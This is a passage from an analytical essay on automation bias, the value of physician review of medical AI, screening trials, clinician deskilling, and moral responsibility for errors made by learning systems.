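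Many experiments cannot detect errors of omission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified something, saw advice, and could then change their answer. Everyone received a recommendation, so nobody could overlook a problem because a system had failed to flag it. The study counted only cases in which people followed wrong advice.

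### A trial with deliberate errors

In the summer of 2025, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether doctors would catch a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which involved 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and for each they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary reference sources, or both.

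Half the physicians received the model's original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), each physician had to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose up to three next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

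| Measure | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the harm on the flawed cases because they include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap of 11.6 points in the reasoning score means a gap of about 23 points on the flawed ones. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was therefore probably larger.

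Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that every physician in the trial had been trained in AI, so the trial can't show whether training protects doctors from automation bias. Untrained physicians might have done much worse.

### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also mislead a doctor. Both groups in the trial received advice from ChatGPT, and only its correctness differed, so the result cannot show whether the doctors trusted a machine more than they would have trusted a person.

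To settle this, researchers would need a control group that receives the same flawed recommendations but believes that a human specialist wrote them. If this group did just as badly, the problem would be how doctors take advice in general. If it did better, doctors would be trusting the machine more than they trust a human specialist. A group with no advice would also be useful, because the Lahore trial compared flawed advice with good advice, and part of the gap may be due to the good advice helping the doctors who received it.

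Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already compared advice under the two labels. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Each participant received six accurate suggestions and two inaccurate ones. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times that the advice was wrong, while 28% and 17% resisted it both times.

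This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although a language model's fluent argument for its mistake might persuade doctors more than the advice in that experiment did. If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, replacing the system with a human adviser would prevent mistakes only if the human gave wrong advice less often. Doctors might still have automation bias, because they could trust both machines and colleagues too much.

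### Confidence signals

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) then tested a way to reduce the problem. In this trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be quite small.

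The signals may have made the physicians more careful, but they also gave them a second opinion. If the light was red because the other models had spotted the mistake, a physician could have done better just by obeying the light. That would be reasonable, since disagreement from a comparable authority is one of Lange's conditions for withholding deference, but the physicians would then be relying on several machines instead of one. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic lights together, so it can't show whether the benchmark figure had any effect by itself.

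The obvious danger is that a wrong recommendation gets a green light, which could happen if all the models share a mistake. Like people, models can also be misled. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found that AI systems that use other programs to interpret medical images sometimes gave up a correct judgement when one of those programs supplied a false finding.

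### Clinicians and non-experts

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared how doctors and the general public use AI advice about skin conditions. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone received correct AI advice on ten photographs and wrong advice on two, which is close to the system's real accuracy. With the advice, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%.

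Some participants saw only the AI system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw the important parts of the image highlighted, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
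| Highlighted regions | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the system more, whether it was right or wrong. Because it was usually right, the people who were most easily misled also gained the most overall, though the overall differences between the four versions were not statistically significant. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the system is right. Compared with a bare answer, a written explanation changes accuracy by

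4.8 × *p* − 6.5 × (1 − *p*)

percentage points. This is positive when *p* is above about 58%, if the effects stay the same at other error rates. Persuasive explanations are therefore a bad idea for a poor system and possibly a good one for an excellent system, even though they make its rare mistakes more harmful.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians made open-ended diagnoses from photographs. Advice raised the accuracy of their first choice by about 21 points, and wrong advice barely changed it. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, so they catch bad explanations, whereas non-experts may use the same explanations to form their opinions.

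That may be true, but without advice the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so even following every wrong suggestion could not have lowered their accuracy by much. The public's task was far easier, with only two possible answers, so wrong advice could do much more harm.

The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred more. This comparison is fairer, but it has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. A student who cannot recognise the disease will be wrong when the AI is wrong, even without deferring to it. Some of the apparent link between inexperience and deference may therefore only reflect that inexperienced people make more mistakes.

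### Why planted errors can mislead

Researchers plant errors in a system's suggestions because real errors are too rare to study in a small trial. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Sánchez notes that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors.

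Suppose a system is right in 98% of cases, and a doctor working alone is right in 80%. If she can't tell its good advice from its bad, she should always follow it, and she will be right 98% of the time. If researchers secretly make half of its recommendations wrong, the same policy will make her right only about 50% of the time. She now looks credulous, but only because the researchers have replaced a system she had good reason to trust with a bad one. The trial has shown that she follows wrong advice when she gets it, as anyone who relies on an imperfect system sometimes will.

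The harm done by flawed advice also depends on how often it occurs. If flawed advice lowers a doctor's score by 23 points, as the Lahore trial suggests, her average score falls by 11.5 points when half of the recommendations are flawed and by about half a point when one in 50 is. To catch that one error, she would have to check all 50 recommendations, and she might wrongly reject some of the good ones.

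Trials that plant errors can overstate doctors' vigilance as well as their trust in the system. A doctor who notices one mistake in a trial may become suspicious of the remaining cases, whereas a doctor on a ward may go for weeks without seeing one. AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs and miss the few errors it makes. The chance of missing any given error could therefore be higher in practice than in the trial, even while the total harm is much lower.

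To show excessive reliance, researchers would have to compare how often doctors follow a system with how often it is right in a type of case that the doctors can recognise. If the system were right in only 40% of yes-or-no cases involving an old rib fracture, and doctors who knew this still followed it in 90% of them, they would clearly be relying on it too much. The study would have to use errors that the system itself makes, at the rate at which they naturally occur. If the system made one error in 50 cases, researchers would need about 5,000 readings to collect 100 errors.

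Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which a statistical classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would not show whether a doctor's own opinion happened to match the chatbot's, or whether a doctor overlooked something because the chatbot had left it out.

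### Time pressure, order and explanations

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the specialists had a time limit for half of the images. Under the time limit, they relied more on the system, and their estimates were further from the truth when it misled them, but they did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often. Some other studies have also found more reliance under time pressure, while others have found less. A doctor in a hurry may accept the system's answer to save effort, or ignore it because reading the output takes time.

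It also matters whether a doctor sees the AI's answer before or after judging the case herself. Gaube and colleagues observe that physicians normally look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, whereas software may show its answer first and lead them to search for evidence that fits it. Xu and colleagues tested both orders. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer first. The order was assigned at random, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain this. But final accuracy was about the same in both orders, so asking the radiologist to record her own reading first would probably protect her independence without making her more accurate on average.

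According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance in general but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. An arrow pointing to a broken rib lets a radiologist check the rib herself, but a layperson who reads that a mole has an irregular border may simply see what the explanation describes. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and the written explanation matched the mole's odd shape and colour to the standard warning signs.

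People may leave even obvious mistakes uncorrected when correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. A hospital that makes its radiologists fill in a long form each time they override an AI system should expect them to override it less often, even when it is wrong.

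### Ignoring good advice

The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people give an algorithm's advice less weight than its record deserves. Researchers can measure the weight that someone gives to advice by asking for an estimate before and after. If *I* is her initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* her final estimate, the weight is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

If a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 20%, learns that the system's estimate is 60%, and settles on 32%, the radiologist has given the advice a weight of 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues report that people on average move only about 30% of the way towards advice, although a weight of about one half would usually be reasonable for an independent adviser. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system gave its advice a weight of 0.54. That might be too high if the system is no more accurate than they are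 and too low if it is much more accurate, so the weight alone cannot show whether they were biased towards the system or averse to it.

Doctors' stated opinions of a system are a poor guide to how they use it. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI system, yet they followed it just as much. Radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD study, however, seemed to give less weight to an AI system's flags than to a colleague's.

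People often stop using a system because of its false alarms. A doctor can also trust the same system too little when it raises an alarm and too much when it does not. Sánchez describes a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that about 88% of its alerts were false and that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A doctor who had answered several false alarms might well ignore the next one, though roughly one in eight was real and sepsis can kill within days. If she also assumed that a patient was safe because there was no alert, she could overlook the cases the program missed.

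## Whether human review improves the result

Hospitals usually require human review of an expert system, so a person must check or approve its output before it takes effect. A radiologist who reviews the system's ratings will correct some of its errors. She will miss others, either because she trusts the system too much (automation bias) or because nobody could have spotted them, and she will sometimes replace a correct rating with a wrong one. Review improves the result only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

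Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of its correct ratings that she wrongly overturns. If each scan has two possible answers, review changes the accuracy by

*c* × (1 − *a*) − *f* × *a*.

The table shows the result for 1,000 scans if she corrects half of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct ratings.

| System's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct ratings spoiled | Accuracy after review |
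|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 18 | 93.2% |
| 96% | 20 | 19 | 96.1% |
| 99% | 5 | 20 | 97.5% |

The same reviewer makes a mediocre system more accurate and an excellent one less accurate, even if she is equally careful with both, because a better system leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct ratings to wrongly overturn. If she catches half of the 99% system's errors, she can overturn no more than about one in 200 of its correct ratings without lowering its accuracy.

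### Doctor, model and both

Two trials with the same written cases compared doctors alone, a language model alone, and doctors using the model. The earlier one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *JAMA Network Open*), gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, and the other half had only their usual sources, such as Google. As in the Lahore trial, graders scored the doctors' reasoning and next steps as well as the final diagnosis.

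GPT-4 barely helped the doctors, although it scored far higher than they did when the researchers gave it the cases directly. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have prompted it badly, since the researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts. The doctors may also have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not test these explanations.

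Some of the same researchers then tried to improve the collaboration. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and criticise both. Some of the seventy doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own, while others answered first and could then revise their answers.

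| Who answered | 2024 trial (median score) | 2026 trial (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 74% | 75% |
| Doctor with the model | 76% | 82% if the doctor answered first, 85% if the model did |
| Model alone | 92% | 87% |

For the model alone, the mean of 87% is a fairer comparison than the 90% in Everett and colleagues' summary, which is a median. The doctors who used the model came within two to five points of it, and the trial found no reliable difference between them and the model alone. The model was much the same in both trials, so most of the improvement probably came from the new way of working, though the later participants were also more used to language models.

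Doctors who answered first improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the model's analysis, and made them worse in 12. But their answers also influenced the model, even though it had instructions to ignore them. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the model answered first. A hospital that wants an independent check should therefore hide each side's answer from the other until both have finished.

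Neither trial found that doctors improved on the model's own answers. Wider reviews had similar findings. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments from many fields. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), pairing people with AI improved results where the people had been better and worsened them where the AI had been better. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, Liu and colleagues found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone, which is a weaker result because the teams may still have matched it.

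*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that teams in Liu's review did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the decision to the other. Approving a finished output is closer to handing over the decision. People might also do better with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues used, and argues that their discouraging average reflects experiments designed with too little attention to human learning. For example, a radiologist who never finds out which of her overrides were right has little chance to improve them.

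There is still little evidence on language models in clinical work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria. Doctors with a model scored about five points higher than doctors without one, but that figure comes from only two studies, and in a new setting the researchers would expect anything from 32 points worse to 41 points better.

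### The case for removing the supervisor

In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that language models already rival or outperform doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing what guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease. They expect that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, doctors who step in to correct its errors will make the results worse. They think AI could be ready to work without supervision in some parts of medicine by 2030.

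Medical Economics reports two reasons given for doubting that human review improves the result. Highly trained experts are especially prone to algorithm aversion, so they will override good advice. Relying on AI may also erode the skills they need to supervise it. The precedent given is chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but programs playing alone did not surpass the best teams of people and programs until 2017.

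Emanuel and colleagues are probably right that medicine is moving toward a point where AI alone outperforms doctors working with AI. Even if doctors are neither averse to algorithms nor losing their skills, an improving system leaves them fewer errors to correct. Emanuel and colleagues are less convincing about how close medicine is to that point. Their main clinical example, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), is the earlier trial, in which GPT-4 scored 92% alone and 76% with a doctor. In the later trial, changing how the doctors used the model closed most of that gap.

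The essay also sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, since models have improved enormously, but for the same reason the results with GPT-4 are weak evidence of how doctors would work with current models. epocrates adds that one of the four authors runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check which studies the essay leaves out, though they don't make its argument wrong.

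Chess is also an easier case than medicine, because a chess program has complete information about the board and the winner is clear. A diagnostic system may lack relevant facts, such as a patient's recent infection, and nobody may ever find out whether its advice was best. Sumant Ranji of the University of California, San Francisco, objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on measurable steps, such as making a diagnosis, need not mean better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. His objection also applies to human review, since showing that a doctor's approval improves a score does not show that it improves patients' health.

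### The case for keeping one

The American Medical Association maintains that doctors must stay in the loop, taking part in each decision. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most people would want a doctor there, but she could examine the patient, explain the options and carry out the treatment without the power to overrule a diagnosis that the system makes better than she does.

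Sermo's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up* reports a survey of 116 American clinicians taken on one day in July 2026. Of these, 99% agreed that physicians should have the final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and 53% chose mandatory physician review as the single most important safeguard. The survey shows what clinicians want, which matters to a hospital that needs their cooperation, but it can't show that their review makes patients safer. Clinicians, like investors, also have a stake in the answer.

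A better defence of human review rests on the limits of the tests. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, accepts that recent results contradict the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, which holds that a person with a computer will outperform either alone. But it notes that the studies isolate complex reasoning, as a licensing exam does, and that many participants had never used advanced AI. It calls for studies with real patients and another look at what only human professionals can provide.

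People can improve the result when the system is not the better judge. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. They gave good marks to an estimated 85% of AI drafts that a physician had revised, 65% of explanations by a physician alone and 53% of those by AI alone. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, since the AI's explanations were no better than the physician's.

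The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written cases in which pooling the answers of several people and several AI systems produced the most reliable diagnoses, because people and machines made different errors. This is evidence for collecting independent opinions, which a hospital could do without letting the radiologist overturn the system's rating by herself.

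### Sorting the cases

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, with or without an AI system's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its predictions did not improve the participants' average accuracy, but seeing the clinical history, which the system did not have, did. A hospital could also divide the cases between the system and its specialists.

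The average combines two opposite effects. The AI system's predictions improved results when the system was confident that a disease was absent, and made them worse when it was unsure. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own impressions, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI system alone, rather than to a radiologist who has seen the system's prediction.

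Based on this result, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has proposed that the AI system read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the system's answer only when they are unsure (*Third annual transplant AI symposium*).

Suppose the system is confident about 700 of 1,000 scans and gets 686 of them right. It gets only 214 of the other 300 right, for a total of 900. If the hospital sends those 300 to radiologists who know the patients' histories, and they get 240 right, the total rises to 926, and the radiologists read less than a third of the scans. But if the scans that are hard for the system are also hard for the radiologists, and they get only 200 right, the total falls to 886. The hospital would have to test its radiologists on the uncertain scans, because their overall accuracy would not show how well they read those.

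### Replacing one of two readers

Breast screening offers an easier compromise, because in many European countries two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them. Using the AI system reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

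*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

| Measure | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
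|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, were 12% less common with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. The published rates imply that it found about 76 more cancers at screening, while only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been noticed within two years. Finding them early could save lives, though some might never have caused harm.

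This is much stronger evidence than a test on written cases, because radiologists were screening real women and the researchers waited two years to see what they had missed. Radiologists tend to overlook cancers that an AI system has not marked, but this did not outweigh the benefits. MASAI supports removing the second reader from many mammograms. However, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show what would happen if AI read them alone.

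### Checking a sample

If a system is good enough to act without approval, specialists could audit a random sample of its outputs afterwards. They might re-examine 200 of 5,000 scans a month, which would take a fraction of the time needed to approve every scan. If the system errs in 2% of cases, the sample would contain about four errors. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 6%, the specialists should find about 12, an increase they would easily notice.

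An audit will not help patients whose scans the auditors did not select, and it can easily miss rare errors, as can a test before the hospital adopts the system. When the auditors disagree with the system, they need better evidence than their own first impression, such as a panel's reading, later scans or biopsy results. The sample must include scans that the system cleared, or the auditors will not find the cancers it missed.

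Hospitals could change arrangements as evidence accumulates. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* recommends continuously adjusting oversight to the task's complexity, the risk and the results. A new system might begin with a radiologist approving every rating, then move to sorting, and then to audits for the scans on which it has performed best.

### Losing the skill to review

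All of these arrangements need people who can still judge a case without the system, and using the system may weaken that ability. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that points out growths during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and then used it on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after.

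Nineteen doctors did these examinations, and each had already done more than 2,000. When they worked without the AI system, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or cancer in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This looks like a rapid loss of skill, but the study was observational, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways its adjustments did not capture. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If they hurried on the days without AI, because they had more patients or found the work tedious, they may have kept the skill but used it less.

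A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using an AI system. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the system. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill by the end.

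The Norwegian result is precise enough that a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely for the experienced doctors, although the two studies counted slightly different things. But the system had not improved these doctors' results while it was on, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The trial provides weaker evidence about the less experienced doctors, because some of them did very few examinations after the system was removed.

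Patients would not necessarily be worse off if their doctors lost skill. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it. Patients whose doctor always has the system might gain more from it than they lose from the doctor's declining skill. But that decline would hurt patients when the system is unavailable, and the doctor would correct fewer of the system's errors when reviewing its output.

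### Who would train the next system

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau worry that a future generation will never acquire the skills that current specialists might lose. Kerr and Millar had earlier argued that the evidence would favour giving better systems authority, and here Kerr considers the consequences. If machines diagnose better, hospitals will need fewer specialists, so fewer people will enter the specialty. Yet developers will still need human judgements to train future systems, especially when a new kind of scanner produces images that no existing system has been trained on.

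Medical records would also change if a machine made nearly every diagnosis, and a new system trained on those records would learn the old one's mistakes. Suppose the system always mistakes a rare infection for a common one, and doctors always treat it accordingly. Froomkin and colleagues ask where data suggesting a different diagnosis would then come from. The patients would do badly, but because they all received the same treatment, nobody could see that another would have worked, and even the people in charge might not know that anything was wrong.

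This problem is more serious when nothing independent of the system can reveal its mistakes. A biopsy will show that a shadow was harmless however the system classified it, and a missed cancer will usually become apparent eventually. But if the only test of a diagnosis is whether a treatment works, and everyone gets the same treatment, a mistake could persist for decades.

Froomkin and colleagues think that medicine may need a substantial corps of researchers to audit the machines. They also propose that the law require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis, and admit that this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor. A radiologist who just clicks "approve" would get little practice and add no independent reading to the records. Having her read a random share of scans without seeing the system's rating would be more useful. She would keep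 her skill, trainees could learn beside her, and her readings would give developers data that did not come from the machine. If she is less accurate than the system, someone should compare the two ratings before anyone treats the patient, so that her practice does not harm the patient.

### Review for the sake of having someone to ask

Hospitals may also keep human review so that a person can answer for each decision. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argue that this practice moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, and that it does not guarantee patients' safety. In their example, a doctor judges a lump in the thyroid to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Like the radiologist with the shadow on the lung, she has to choose between her own judgment and the tool's. If she overrides the tool, she has to document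 and justify her decision.

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to a cursory approval. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* sets out four conditions for effective review. The reviewer must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. A radiologist with ten seconds per scan lacks at least the time to assess the output, so her signature gives the patient someone to complain to but very little protection.

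Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions may lower the accuracy of a system that is much better than she is. If the system were 99% accurate, the reviewer in the opening example would reduce the number of correct results by about 15 in every 1,000. A hospital that kept her only so that patients had someone to ask would therefore misread more scans.

A doctor can explain what the system found, how often it is right about similar scans and what the patient can do next, without first approving the system's rating. She could also reopen the case if the patient mentions something the system was never told, such as a recent infection. This arrangement would probably give patients someone to ask with less risk of a wrong diagnosis than requiring a doctor's approval of each rating, so wanting an explanation gives them little reason to accept the greater risk.

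## Whether a specialist can be blamed for an error they could not detect

A doctor who has to explain an expert system's mistake to a patient may not be to blame for it, since blame requires that the doctor had enough control and knowledge to do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people usually excuse someone who had no other choice.

Suppose a system estimates a 2% chance that a shadow is cancer, and its past estimates have been accurate. The patient would want a biopsy only if the chance were above 10%, so the radiologist advises her to wait. Six months later the shadow turns out to be cancer. The radiologist had some control, since she could have recommended a biopsy, and she knew that one in 50 patients with this estimate has cancer. But she couldn't tell that this patient had it, and to be sure of catching that one cancer she would have had to recommend a biopsy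 to all 50. She is not to blame, because her advice was right given the evidence she had.

A specialist's excuse is weaker if she could easily have had better evidence. Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, cites the philosopher Ronald Milo, who held that ignorance excuses people only if nobody could reasonably expect them to have avoided it. A radiologist who never opened a file that recorded an earlier cancer would fail this test. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule and causes an accident. The driver is still responsible because drivers have a duty to know the rule.

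Working conditions affect how much we can reasonably expect of a specialist. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one operator testified that she had become used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patients' safety. She ignored them and missed an overdose. She could have investigated every message, but few people would keep doing that after dozens of harmless ones, so whoever designed the messages seems more to blame than she does.

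People can also detect an error but abandon their own correct answer. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which tracked aircraft with an advanced system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 passengers. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not object because they thought Aegis gave the cruiser's crew information they lacked. The captains may have been reasonable to doubt their own identification, but keeping quiet was much less reasonable, since a radio call would have taken almost no effort. Likewise, a radiologist who follows the system against her own reading could be blameless for following it but still be to blame for not telling anyone she disagreed.

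### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harms for which nobody is to blame. He called this a responsibility gap. Johnson (2014) quotes the central passage in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
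2. A learning system can change its own rules while it runs, so neither its makers nor its users control or foresee its particular outputs.
3. The machine cannot be blamed either.
4. When such an output harms someone, therefore, nobody is to blame.

In a responsibility gap, even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to say who was responsible for what. The Therac-25 overdoses, for example, had several causes, including software errors, inadequate testing and a poor investigation of the first accidents. Investigators found it hard to blame any one person, but many of those involved could have acted better.

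Matthias thought that people must either accept such gaps in responsibility or give up the machines. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that armies should not use them. That conclusion would be hard to defend in a hospital, where giving up a system that outperforms the radiologists would mean more missed cancers. Patients presumably care more about having their cancer found than about being able to blame someone if it is missed.

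The premise about control is true only in a limited sense. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points out that developers choose a system's goal, training data and limits, and other people choose when to use it. But these choices do not determine what it will do in every situation. A hospital could stop the system from learning after installation and still be unable to predict how it will rate the next scan. Matthias's argument therefore does not depend on machines continuing to change their own rules.

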